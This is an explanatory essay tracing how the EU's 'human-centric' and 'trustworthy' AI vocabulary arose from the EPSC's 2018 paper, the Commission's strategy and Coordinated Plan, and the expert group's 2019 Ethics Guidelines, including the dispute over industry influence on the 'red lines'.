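# The European Political Strategy Centre and the origins of the EU's "human-centric" and "trustworthy" AI policy

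## The EPSC's March 2018 paper and the Commission's April strategy

The European Union uses the words "human-centric" and "trustworthy" to describe the artificial intelligence (AI) it wants. Both appear in the first article of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on AI, but neither started out as a legal term. "Human-centric" came into EU policy from more than one source in 2017 and early 2018. One of its early users was the European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC), a small advisory office in Brussels that worked for the European Commission. In late March 2018 the EPSC published "The Age of Artificial Intelligence: Towards a European Strategy for Human-Centric Machines". On 25 April the Commission published its EU-wide strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018). The paper probably shaped the strategy to some extent, but most of what the two have in common is older than the paper,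 and the most distinctive part of the paper is almost absent from the strategy.

### An office that advised the president

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws that the European Parliament and the member states' ministers then amend and adopt. Jean-Claude Juncker, its president from 2014 to 2019, launched the EPSC in November 2014 to replace an older unit, the Bureau of European Policy Advisers. The European Commission (2014) gave it teams for economics, social affairs, sustainable development, foreign affairs, institutions and communication, but none for technology. Ann Mettler became its head that December. The EPSC reported directly to the president. Its mandate, as given in EU Monitor's *European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC)*, was to provide him and the College of commissioners with analysis and advice on his priorities, and to keep in touch with think tanks and civil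 society. By May 2017 the European Commission (2017) was describing the office's mission more boldly, as to "innovate and disrupt".

Before her appointment, Mettler ran the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank whose donors in 2013 included Google, IBM, Oracle and Telefónica. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in *Appointment of head of Commission's 'think-tank' highlights inadequate conflict of interest assessment* (2015) that the Commission had not looked properly at those ties, which cast doubt on the independence of the advice Juncker would get. The Commission replied that it had found no current conflict of interest and would keep Mettler out of any tender connected with the Lisbon Council. The complaint is weak evidence about the AI paper because it concerns a hiring procedure and is three years older. It is more relevant where the EPSC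 advised on how to regulate.

Juncker's successor, Ursula von der Leyen, kept the office and renamed it IDEA. According to the European Commission's *Inspire, Debate, Engage and Accelerate Action*, it still reports directly to the president. "Digital, Technology, and Innovation" is one of the five clusters in its new mandate, as reproduced in AALEP's *I.D.E.A. The Executive Think Tank of the European Commission*. The EPSC had returned to AI in 2019 with a study of automation and jobs that Juncker commissioned from Michel Servoz. According to SwissCore's *EPSC study*, its main advice was to put the retraining of mid-career workers first.

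The AI paper was an EPSC "strategic note", which bound nobody, not even the Commission. The April strategy was a Communication, a policy document that the College of Commissioners adopts and sends to the other EU institutions. A Communication commits the Commission politically and sets out what it intends to fund or propose, but it creates no duty that a court could enforce. A regulation, such as the AI Act, is law throughout the EU once Parliament and the Council have adopted it. A think-tank note can therefore affect policy only if a body with more authority takes up its ideas, and the April strategy is the obvious place to look for evidence of that.

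### What was already in circulation

Parliament had already adopted a resolution in February 2017 asking the Commission to propose civil-law rules for robots, mainly on who pays when one causes damage. It wanted the Commission to consider, among other options, a status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous robots.

On 31 May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), in which employers, trade unions and other organised groups advise the EU institutions, adopted the opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) on its own initiative. The EESC rejected legal personality for robots or AI, arguing that it would weaken the preventive effect of liability law and invite abuse. A manufacturer who can shift the blame to the machine has less reason to make it safe. The EESC called instead for a "human-in-command" approach, which Catelijne Muller, the member who drafted the opinion,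 described in the EESC press release as one "where machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". This control included deciding whether, when and how to use AI for a task.

That is narrower than "human-centric", a term that does not occur in the release, and easier to apply, because one can ask whether a person is in command of a given system. In *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Agence Europe reported Muller's rule that a human should make high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help, and that a machine may make other decisions so long as a human can explain its reasons. The committee also asked for a pan-European ethical code and European standards, and suggested that a certificate or label for AI could give the EU a competitive advantage.

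Governments were using the phrase "human-centric AI" by September 2017, six months before the EPSC's paper. In the Turin declaration of the G7 (2017), ministers for industry and communications said that they shared a vision of "human-centric A.I." as a driver of innovation and digital growth. The G7 is a forum of seven large industrial democracies, four of which were then EU members, and the EU also takes part. An annex on AI came closer to a definition, describing a human-centric approach as one "in harmony with our laws, our policies and our values". It then listed topics to study and discuss, including jobs, privacy, accountability and workforce skills, but the ministers committed to little beyond further dialogue.

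Innovation ministers of the same countries met in Montreal on 27 and 28 March 2018, as the EPSC's paper was reaching its readers. In their statement, the G7 (2018) ministers wished to build on "the common vision of human-centric AI". They paired this vision with support for market-led innovation, industry-led work on safety and the free flow of information, and they opposed unjustified rules that force companies to store data in a particular country. They also described trust as a condition of growth. Later in 2018, the G7 heads of government traced the human-centric vision to the Turin declaration. The phrase therefore has a documented history that does not involve the EPSC. The Commission had been involved in the G7's work, and said in its April strategy that it had encouraged the group's talks on the ethics of AI.

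The Commission wrote its strategy at the request of the European Council, the meeting of the EU's heads of state and government. In October 2017 the leaders called for "a sense of urgency" about AI, along with strong protection of data and digital rights and high ethical standards, and invited the Commission to propose a European approach. Their request therefore already combined competitiveness with ethics.

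On 9 March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the Commission, published a statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems. It set out ethical principles drawn from the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The same day, three commissioners, Andrus Ansip, Carlos Moedas and Mariya Gabriel, announced that the Commission would set up an expert group on AI. Ansip said that "trust is a must." According to the press release, which WiredGov carried as *Artificial intelligence*, the experts were to help build a wider alliance of interested parties, support the AI initiative due in April, and draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year, based on fundamental rights and the ethics group's statement. Applications to join the group would close on 9 April.

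### The EPSC's argument

The EPSC's paper was out by 28 March, when Delft Design for Values' *The Age of AI; Towards a European Strategy for Human-Centric Machines* (2018) announced it as just published. The EPSC had held a high-level policy hearing in connection with the paper, and the Delft computer scientist Virginia Dignum took part. The paper's summary, which PubAffairs Bruxelles republished as *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a remark by the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died two weeks earlier, that AI might be the biggest event in the history of civilisation or the worst.

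The EPSC went on to argue that the United States and China were racing for dominance in AI, while Europe had yet to establish its own position. In its view, Europe needed first-rate research and had to bring AI into business and public administration quickly. Computing power, better algorithms and large amounts of data had driven the recent progress, and Europe would have to act on all three together.

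European privacy law rests on data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may collect only the personal data its purpose requires. This appears to put Europe at a disadvantage in AI, because systems that learn from data do better with more of it, and the EPSC conceded that personal data flowed more freely in China. But the EPSC argued that in the long run there would be no digital prosperity without the well-being of citizens, and that Europe could make this its competitive edge.

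The summary does not explain how this would happen, and it needs to. If a lead in AI tends to grow, because better products attract more users and more users yield more data, competitors may win the market before any long-run benefit appears. The usual argument is that people will use, and give their data to, systems they have reason to trust not to harm them, so high standards enlarge the market. That is an empirical claim, and it could be false, since many people use services they do not trust.

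The EPSC was more conventional on skills. It expected AI to automate many present-day tasks and said Europe was short of AI specialists. It recommended training people for "interactive, cognitive and non-routine occupations" and keeping efficient safety nets for those who lost out.

The paper devoted one part to "human-centric" AI, on which the EPSC had its own view. It argued that in an AI-augmented society "power asymmetries and inequalities are magnified", and that this was a public concern because AI was becoming part of the infrastructure on which much economic and social life depends. The EPSC wanted high and transparent quality standards, worldwide if possible, and continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society. It also wanted governments to update older tools, including competition policy, which restrains dominant companies. It said Europe should use its values to build global norms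 for the technology.

By the end of March 2018, the G7 and the EPSC were using "human-centric" in quite different ways. The G7 used it in statements alongside growth and open markets, while the EPSC used it to argue for watching, and if necessary restraining, whoever gained power from AI.

### The April strategy

The Commission's strategy had three aims, usually called its pillars: to boost the EU's technological and industrial capacity, to prepare for social and economic change, and to ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". The Commission defined AI as systems that display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and acting, with some autonomy, to reach specific goals.

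The first pillar is the longest and contains most of the figures. The European Commission put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. Public and private spending on AI research and development in the EU was an estimated €4–5 billion in 2017. The initial target was "at least EUR 20 billion by the end of 2020", a total for the three years from 2018 to 2020, or around €7 billion a year. The target for the following decade was more than €20 billion a year, almost triple that annual sum.

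The Commission planned to raise its own AI spending under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, by about 70 per cent, to around €1.5 billion over the three years. It expected existing partnerships with industry to add €2.5 billion, bringing the total to a fifth of the target. The rest depended on member states and companies, which the Commission could encourage but not instruct. Twenty-four member states and Norway had signed a declaration of cooperation on AI on 10 April, and the Commission planned to agree a coordinated plan with the member states by the end of the year.

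The term "human-centric" appears only once in the strategy, in the second pillar, on work and education. The Commission wrote that workers whose jobs may change or vanish must have every opportunity to learn new skills, as well as support while they move between jobs. It called investing in people in this way "a cornerstone of a human-centric, inclusive approach to AI". EU structural funds were already putting €27 billion into skills over 2014–2020, including €2.3 billion specifically for digital skills. Here "human-centric" refers to what governments owe people whom machines displace, rather than to how machines should be designed or regulated.

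A phrase similar to "human-centric" appears in footnote 27, where the Commission wrote that all EU support for AI research would aim at "responsible AI", "putting the human at the centre". The footnote referred to Responsible Research and Innovation, a strand of the Commission's research funding, and not to the EPSC or the G7. The Commission described the strategy as a whole in other words, such as AI "for good and for all". A reader in April 2018 would have had little reason to expect that "human-centric" would soon become the EU's name for its approach.

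Trust, by contrast, comes up throughout the text. The third pillar opens with the need for "an environment of trust and accountability". According to the strategy, trust would be built by the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which was to apply from 25 May 2018, by research into explaining how AI systems reach their results, and by a working system of compensation for people harmed by products. In all these passages trust is an attitude that citizens and customers have or lack. The term "trustworthy AI" does not occur. Trust can increase through advertising or by accident, but calling a system trustworthy means saying that it deserves trust, and someone then has to define what that requires. In April 2018 the Commission had left that task to the experts it was about to appoint.

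The Commission's April strategy gave the planned guidelines a limited role, as "a first step to address ethical concerns". They would cover issues including fairness, safety, transparency and the future of work. The strategy said that self-regulation could provide a first set of benchmarks, but that public authorities had to ensure the law respected fundamental rights. The Commission proposed no general law on AI, but would review existing law "if necessary". It made its firmest legal promises on liability, undertaking to publish guidance on the Product Liability Directive and a report on gaps in the rules by mid-2019.

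### How much came from the EPSC

The EPSC did not prompt the strategy, since the heads of government had asked for one five months before its paper came out, and on 9 March the Commission had announced it for April. Nor did the paper prompt the ethics guidelines, which the Commission had promised in the same announcement. If any outside body prompted the guidelines, the EESC has the stronger claim. In EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy*, Muller welcomed the expert group as a full response to her committee's request of nine months earlier, which had included an ethical code. She had an interest in crediting her committee, and the European Council had also asked for ethical standards in the meantime, but the committee's request did come before the Commission's decision.

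The dates show only that the published paper cannot have set these decisions in motion. But the EPSC sat inside the Commission and reported to its president. Its drafts could have reached officials working on the strategy weeks before outsiders saw the paper, and its staff could have made their case in meetings that left no public record. The hearing is another possible channel, since Dignum, like Muller, later joined the expert group. Judging whether the paper influenced the content of the strategy requires comparing the texts.

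Much of what the EPSC's paper and the Commission's strategy have in common was widely held at the time. The EPSC, the EESC and the European Council all wanted Europe to combine competitiveness with ethics. The EESC had urged the EU in 2017 to take the lead on global standards, and calls for retraining were widespread. The strategy also promises to monitor AI's effects on society and the labour market, which matches one of the EPSC's requests, but the idea is hardly distinctive.

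One similarity is harder to attribute to phrases in common use. After defending European data protection, the EPSC wrote in its summary, "This is where Europe can create a competitive edge for itself." The European Commission praised the new privacy law for building trust, which it considered essential in the long term, and then wrote, "This is where the EU's sustainable approach to technologies creates a competitive edge". The two sentences have nearly the same wording and come at the same point in the argument. The Commission also explained, as the EPSC's summary did not, that privacy law creates this advantage by building trust. Someone may have drafted one passage with the other at hand, or both may derive from an earlier briefing. Either way, this is the best textual evidence that the EPSC's thinking reached the strategy, though it concerns the economics of privacy, not the meaning of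 "human-centric".

The April strategy left out what the EPSC had said about the meaning of "human-centric". It does not discuss power asymmetries or propose updating competition policy. The closest it comes is a footnote saying that interoperability standards help to ensure fair competition. The Commission cited the EPSC's paper in footnote 12, but as further reading for the observation that countries have adopted approaches to AI "which reflect their own political, economic, cultural and social systems". It gave the title as "The Age of Artificial Intelligence" and omitted the subtitle, which referred to human-centric machines.

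The strategy cites the EPSC a second time in footnote 56. In the main text, the Commission concedes that AI may require a review of both general and sector-specific rules. In the footnote, it adds that for any new regulatory proposals it "applies the Innovation Principle", a set of tools and guidelines meant to keep its initiatives "innovation friendly", and links to an EPSC strategic note on the subject. If Corporate Europe Observatory's worry about the EPSC's closeness to technology companies applies to the April strategy, it applies to this footnote, because the Commission presents the principle as a working rule for writing future law. It cited the EPSC's paper on human-centric machines only with a "see also".

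## How "trusted AI" became "trustworthy AI", June to December 2018

In June 2018 the Commission appointed the 52 members of the expert group it had announced in March, officially the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). The group had to write two documents, a set of ethics guidelines and a set of recommendations on policy and investment. According to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the recommendations would feed into new policy, the evaluation of existing laws and the EU's next digital strategy. Smuha (2019) wrote in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the guidelines were for people who build or use AI systems, and the recommendations were for EU institutions and governments.

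Nathalie Smuha had coordinated the group from inside the Commission, so her account of the Commission's aims is an insider's. She said governments and international bodies were publishing so many sets of AI principles that an organisation working across the EU could not tell which to follow. She said the Commission wanted a single European set, practical enough that signing up to it could not become "an empty PR-exercise".

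### The first meeting

The group first met in Brussels on 27 June, with 44 of its 52 members present. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list twenty Commission officials. Ten came from DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy, whose deputy head, Khalil Rouhana, chaired the opening session. The rest came from the office of Commissioner Mariya Gabriel, the departments for research, industry and justice, and the Commission's science service. Nobody from the EPSC is on the list, though it may have influenced the group by other routes. Lack of room is unlikely to explain its absence, since the observers included the World Bank, the Japanese mission to the EU and the EU Satellite Centre. A representative of the Commission's ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics, presented their March statement. Smuha called that statement the experts' first theoretical input.

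Lucilla Sioli, a director at DG CONNECT, explained that one working group would handle the ethics guidelines and the other the policy and investment recommendations. Three workshops would bring in outsiders, and the European AI Alliance, an online forum that already had a thousand members, would supply comments. By the autumn, the plan was to publish a draft of the guidelines at the end of 2018, the final version around March 2019 and the recommendations around May.

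When the members split up to discuss ethics, they strongly expressed "an overarching need to retain human control over AI". This is closer to the "human-in-command" approach of the European Economic and Social Committee than to the EPSC's worries about concentrated power. Catelijne Muller, who had drafted the committee's opinion, was present, but the minutes do not attribute the remark to anyone. The members also agreed that the guidelines should not repeat rights already protected by law or lead to too much or too little regulation of AI.

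During questions, a member asked that the ethical framework be developed "in parallel with a legal framework" to protect consumers, and that the group's mandate reflect this. The Commission agreed only that implementation would need to cover legal protections. The discussion groups later reported that ethical and legal structures "must go hand in hand", and that people needed assurance that systems could be "developed and used in a trustworthy manner". The word "trustworthy" was therefore in the group's papers from the first day, but it described how people should develop and use AI and was not yet the name of a kind of AI.

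### The September workshop

Over the summer the Commission and the group settled on a different term, "trusted AI". It was the topic of the first session on the draft agenda of 29 August for the group's first workshop. That agenda, the European Commission's *AI HLEG* (2018), used the term to mean "responsible and safe" AI, and the session was also to cover how trusted AI could help European businesses succeed. The slides from the workshop, in the European Commission's *First Workshop* (2018), replaced "safe" with "robust". Before the workshop, one member of the public had objected in the European Commission's *European AI Alliance input for the first workshop of the AI HLEG* that "trust" was too intuitive a word and that the experts urgently needed "appropriate indicators".

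On 20 September the members, observers and some invited experts divided into four groups, all of which discussed trusted AI. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) gives the working definition, which required "the right ethical intent when dealing with AI" and "the correct implementation thereof". For example, a developer who means to treat all patients equally but trains a diagnostic system on records from only some of them would meet the first requirement but not the second.

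The stated reason for pursuing trusted AI was that without trust, consumers and other users "will shy away from adopting AI even if beneficial", and society would lose the benefits. The workshop report offers no evidence for this, and the session on industry's use of AI gives some grounds for doubt. Experts in that session attributed slow uptake among companies mainly to a lack of suitable staff, money and data. They said medium-sized firms saw the benefits but did not have the people. Trust came up mainly in connection with consumers and healthcare, where the adoption argument is more plausible.

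Some experts preferred "trustworthy" to "trusted", "because it is in our hands to demonstrate positive outcomes" that would generate trust. The distinction matters because users may trust a system that leaks their data and refuse one that is safe, whereas trustworthiness depends on the system and the people behind it.

The two words also call for different measures. A campaign that makes the public feel better about AI could make it more trusted, and participants did propose educating citizens partly to increase their trust. But the campaign would not by itself make AI trustworthy, which requires measures that other participants proposed, such as audits, checks throughout a system's life, and redress for people it harms. One remark was that there were as yet "no guarantees that data-driven systems are trustworthy", so someone had to develop them.

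The September definition of "trusted AI" already described trustworthiness. It referred to good intent and correct implementation, which depend on the developer rather than on what users feel. The experts who wanted "trustworthy" were asking for a term that matched the definition.

Others objected more fundamentally that trust is about "the application of AI, not about AI itself ...". On this view, whether a face-recognition program is trustworthy depends on whether someone uses it to reunite families or to find dissidents, two uses raised at the workshop. Changing "trusted" to "trustworthy" does not answer this objection, because the adjective still describes the technology rather than its use. A partial reply is that some faults, such as errors that mostly affect one group of people, remain whoever uses the system. Several participants concluded that trust depended more on the makers of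 AI than on the tool or its use, and that trusted AI would "ultimately be about trusted entities and organisations".

It is unknown whether Commission officials, the group's two vice-chairs or a company first suggested the term "trusted AI". The term was on the Commission's agenda in August, and the vice-chairs presented a draft structure built on it at the workshop. It would also suit a company with something to sell, but the workshop report usually attributes opinions to "some experts" and never to a named firm. Industry's interests were well represented in the discussion, where participants wanted trusted AI to help European businesses and not obstruct them.

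Many of the experts also did not want a new law. In the session on transparency and accountability, which two of the four groups held, "the reigning opinion" was that there should be no AI-specific regulation, because ordinary law was general enough. The same session produced a call for a legal framework to secure consumers' trust, and for a rule that AI should never hide its identity. Most of the tools discussed were voluntary, though, and the choice of word matters more in a voluntary scheme because no court will rule on what it requires.

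### The Coordinated Plan

While the experts were drafting, a group of member-state officials worked with Norway, Switzerland and the Commission between June and November to prepare the Coordinated Plan promised in the April strategy. The slides in the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), from Helsinki on 8 and 9 October, include plans for a joint dinner at mixed tables, where each group would comment on the other's progress.

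The Commission published the plan on 7 December. It consists of a short Communication, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and a much longer, detailed annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Smuha counted around 70 actions that the Commission and the member states had committed to. The member states' commitments were weaker. In the annex, the Commission mostly promises what it "will" do, while member states "are encouraged" or "are invited" to act, for instance by adopting a national AI strategy by mid-2019. Five member states had a strategy with its own budget: France, Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Germany. In her survey of EU policy, Stix (2021) describes the plan as non-binding, and as perhaps the first attempt by a set of countries at light-touch coordination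 on governing AI.

The headline targets had not changed since April. The European Commission now added that about €7 billion of the eventual €20 billion a year would have to be public money. It proposed that the EU itself spend at least €1 billion a year on AI from 2021 to 2027. This included up to €1.5 billion over the period for sites where companies could test AI products in realistic conditions, and up to €1 billion for a common European data space. For 2020, the plan included €100 million for start-ups in AI and blockchain and €50 million for networks of research centres. The larger sums depended on a budget that the EU had not yet adopted. The plan's list of actions on ethics and regulation includes no funding figures.

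The December plan changed the Commission's vocabulary more than its targets. In April the Commission had used "human-centric" once, about retraining workers. In December it wrote that the same strategy "places people at the centre", and called this "human-centric AI". The closest passage in the April text is a footnote on research funding, so the Commission was in effect summarising its strategy with an idea from a footnote and a term it had used for something else. The plan also applied the term to foreign policy, with Europe "promoting a human-centric approach in the global context", and to a type of product, with a pilot fund for innovative companies that would support "the next generation of human-centric AI technologies". Neither the Communication nor the annex explains how an official choosing among applicants would recognise such a technology.

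The plan did define "ethics by design". Developers were to build in ethical and legal principles from the start of design, on the basis of data protection law, "competition law compliance" and the "absence of data bias". Two of those three items are existing law, so much of the principle amounts to planning early for legal duties that a company has anyway. The mention of competition law only slightly resembles the EPSC's paper. The EPSC wanted governments to update competition policy because AI magnifies power, whereas under the plan developers would comply with the rules as they stand. The plan is also inconsistent about how firmly to apply the principle. In one passage the Commission "will explore how to introduce" it into its calls for research proposals, and in another it "will firmly respect and anchor" it there.

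"Made in Europe" appears in the annex's title and in the aim of "ethical, secure and cutting-edge AI made in Europe". At the September workshop, someone had suggested an "excellent AI made in the EU" trademark to improve the EU's communication. "Made in Europe" conflates a system's origin with its quality. European and American companies can both build good or harmful systems, so the slogan helps a buyer only if it is backed by a standard.

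The plan uses both "trusted" and "trustworthy". The annex opens with the aim "to develop trusted AI based on ethical and societal values" and later states the hope of making the EU "a world leader in ethical, trusted AI". But it also calls for investment in technologies that are "trustworthy", and one heading in the Communication reads "Strengthening excellence in trustworthy AI technologies". The Commission therefore used "trustworthy" in print before the experts used it in a title.

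### The draft of 18 December

The experts changed the title of their guidelines late. In Helsinki it was still "Draft AI Ethics Guidelines for Trusted AI", and Virginia Dignum, who had taken part in the EPSC's policy hearing, was helping to lead the subgroup on implementation. The slides of the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), dated 8 November, still listed that subgroup as "Implementation of Trusted AI". On 18 December the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The members who had objected in September had evidently won the argument in those six weeks, but neither the slides nor the draft records who made the case or whether the Commission's own drafting played a part.

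The experts gave the new term the most prominent place in the text. "Trustworthy AI will be our north star", they wrote, because people can enjoy the full benefits of AI only if they can trust it. This argument about adoption had not changed since September, but the experts now added a warning that citizens and consumers might hold back unless AI was "demonstrably worthy of trust". The word "demonstrably" links being trustworthy to being trusted, because outsiders will trust a system that deserves it only if they can see that it does. The experts also accepted part of the objection that AI is only a tool, and counted trust in the laws that govern AI, and in the companies and public bodies that supply it, as forms of trust in AI.

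Commenting on the draft, the International Institute of Communications' *Build a Trustworthy Framework, and They Will Come* (2019) credited the group with a new term that combined ethics with safety. The word "trustworthy" was already in use, including in the group's own papers, but the draft now defined it by that combination.

Stix read the Coordinated Plan as treating "trusted AI" and "human-centric AI" as connected ideas, but the plan had not explained the connection. In the draft, being human-centric is one of the things that make AI trustworthy. The glossary defines the human-centric approach as one in which "human values are always the primary consideration" and the goal is citizens' well-being. It adds that AI should not be "a means in itself", apparently a slip for "an end in itself", the wording in the main text.

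Just after telling developers to make AI human-centric, the experts asked them to pay special attention to "asymmetries of power or information", such as those between employers and employees. The EPSC had written of "power asymmetries" in its own account of human-centric AI, and the April strategy had dropped the subject. Dignum could have brought the idea from the EPSC to the experts. But the phrase is common in labour and consumer law, and the experts meant particular relationships, whereas the EPSC had meant the distribution of power across a whole society.

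Trustworthy AI in this draft had two components. It had to respect fundamental rights, applicable regulation and core principles and values, which the experts called "ethical purpose", and it had to be "technically robust and reliable", since poorly engineered systems can do harm even when well meant. The first component came directly from September's "ethical intent". The second was narrower than September's "correct implementation", which had covered any means of putting values into practice. The experts gave that wider task its own chapter, with ten requirements, including human oversight, which the June meeting had requested. They treated obeying the law as part of ethical purpose rather than as a separate component, and assumed that developers were already doing so.

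## The 2019 Ethics Guidelines and the dispute over them

The expert group published its final Guidelines on 8 April 2019, a little over nine months after it first met. They were voluntary for companies and public bodies. The text starts with fundamental rights, moves on to ethical principles and practical requirements, and ends with a list of questions to ask about any given AI system.

### From rights to questions

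The experts began with rights that EU law already protects, such as dignity, individual freedom and equality. Their December draft gives an example of deriving a practice from a right. Human dignity means that people have worth simply because they are human, so they should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To respect autonomy, a developer needs people's informed consent.

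The final version has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The last is the experts' word for making AI both understandable and accountable. From these four they derived seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed choices and step in when needed
- technical robustness and safety, including resistance to attack
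- privacy and the proper handling of data
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability, including audits and redress

Trustworthy AI also gained a third component. It now had to be lawful, ethical and robust, and the experts considered each necessary but not sufficient.

Transparency is an example of how the levels connect. It follows from the principle of explicability, and the experts divided it into traceability, explainability and communication. Suppose a developer is building a system that helps a bank decide on loans. The traceability questions in the assessment list are about whether the developer has documented how the system was trained and tested, including which data the developer chose and how. The explainability questions cover how far people can understand the system's decisions, how much those decisions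 influence the bank's own, why the bank is using the system for this task, and whether the developer tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model that would do the job. The communication questions are about whether the applicant knows that she is dealing with an AI system and can find out the reasons and criteria behind the result.

These questions are good, and much more specific than a promise to be transparent. But the list sets no pass mark, so a developer can answer "no" to several of them and still sell the system. Some of the questions also had no settled technical answer. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta pointed out that making an algorithm easier to explain can make it less accurate. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at TU Vienna, told them that the work on the Guidelines had mainly shown that explainability needed more research.

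The experts themselves had doubts about the list. According to Smuha, they had planned to try it out on a few real uses before releasing it, but the Commission's deadline left no time, so they proposed a public trial instead. The trial ended on 1 December 2019. According to the European Commission, the group presented the final list as a self-assessment checklist in July 2020.

### What the comments changed

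More than 500 people and organisations commented on the December draft during a six-week consultation. Smuha reports that some found its tone too negative about AI and others too optimistic. The comments still led to substantive changes on several points.

The most important change was the separation of law from ethics. The draft had treated obeying the law as part of having an "ethical purpose". Many commenters objected that this was confusing at best, and at worst invited ethics washing, the use of voluntary commitments to delay or replace binding law. A company may decline to follow an ethical guideline but not a statute, and a text that mixes the two makes both look optional. The group asked a small legal task force to remove the confusion from the draft, and "lawful" became a separate component of trustworthy AI.

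In the 2019 Ethics Guidelines, the experts told developers to comply with all applicable law but did not explain what that law required of an AI system. Fanny Hidvegi of the digital rights organisation Access Now was a member of the expert group. In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, she and Daniel Leufer praised the experts for grounding their principles in human rights, but complained that they "entirely omit the legal component". Hidvegi and Leufer wanted the Commission to map the existing law and identify the gaps.

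Commenters also asked what to do when two requirements conflict. Checking a system for bias, for example, may require personal data that privacy rules discourage anyone from collecting. The draft had recommended little more than documenting and communicating such tensions. The final Guidelines added a section on trade-offs, which says that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against other goods. It also says that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on the system "should not proceed in that form".

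The experts had taken the slogan "made in Europe" from the Coordinated Plan. Commenters thought it too narrow, since people in Europe need the same protection from a system built in California as from one built in Munich. Smuha compared this to the EU's privacy law, which also binds foreign companies in some circumstances.

The draft had also included a fifth principle, beneficence or "do good", under which AI systems should improve individual and collective well-being. It came from AI4People, a project whose lead author, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was a member of the group. Smuha lists beneficence among the points the members disputed most, and says the split was often not between industry and everyone else. She does not give the arguments, but a duty to do good is much harder for an ordinary product to meet than a duty to avoid harm. The makers of a harmless video game, for example,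 might struggle to meet it. The experts dropped the principle but kept part of its content in the requirement of societal and environmental well-being, the only wholly new heading among the seven. They produced the other six by merging the draft's ten, for instance by combining robustness with safety.

### Industry and the red lines

Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies, including Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. The other 29 were 19 academics and 10 people from civil society, according to slides by Thomas Metzinger, a group member and philosopher at the University of Mainz, that are hosted by the European Parliament. Klöver and Fanta added the lobby associations to the companies and arrived at 26, exactly half the group. Access Now slightly overstated the share when it wrote of a "majority" of business representatives. Only four members were philosophers, and none was an academic specialist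 in data protection. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by an employee, by the lobby association Digitaleurope and by the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

Metzinger and Pachl described a specific case of industry influence. Metzinger said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry representatives then pressed to have the term itself removed. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl,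 the head of Digitaleurope, as the person who got "red lines" taken out. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

The public consultation probably contributed little to this. The December draft already discussed such uses under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", and the experts admitted that they had not agreed on how serious the concerns were. They also noted that autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage. The final version still discusses covert AI, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons, but as concerns that developers should consider carefully.

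The Guidelines do not name any specific use of AI as unacceptable. Without red lines set in advance, the developer who wants to sell a system also decides whether it offends against human dignity. Metzinger went further, telling Klöver and Fanta that "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document". That is an overstatement, because the Guidelines contain a passage on absolute rights, and he concedes in his own slides that some situations allow no acceptable trade-off.

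Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, defended the process. The members adopted the Guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the others. Each member had the right to write a dissenting opinion, but none did, including Metzinger. She considered complaints that the Guidelines were voluntary "wrongly addressed", because the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and an expert group cannot make law.

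The argument about the mandate is sound, but it does not account for the red lines, because voluntary guidelines can still list things that nobody who signs up to them should do. The argument from consensus is weaker still. A consensus rule stops one faction from forcing a sentence into a text, but it also helps a determined faction keep one out, which is what Metzinger and Pachl said had happened. The absence of dissents shows that all 52 preferred this document to none. Metzinger expressed this preference in his op-ed for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" and also the best text on the subject in the world.

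Both main witnesses were parties to the dispute, and Bergmann's role shows that company employees did not all want the same thing. Still, the two accounts agree, and Smuha does not contradict them. The red lines were probably removed because of industry pressure.

Ethics washing is a more serious charge because it concerns motive. In his slides, Metzinger defined it as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Times Higher Education reported that he told university leaders in Paris that corporations had made an "industry" of it. The best evidence that the Guidelines caused any delay comes from Pachl, who was to draft the group's proposals on regulation with Bonefeld-Dahl. That work had stopped in November 2018 for fear that the ethics text would be late. The pause suited companies that wanted no new law, but this does not show that they arranged it, since the Commission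 had set the timetable. The pause was fairly short. In June 2019 the same group, with the same share of industry members, recommended that the Commission explore binding rules, and the EU later banned some uses of AI.

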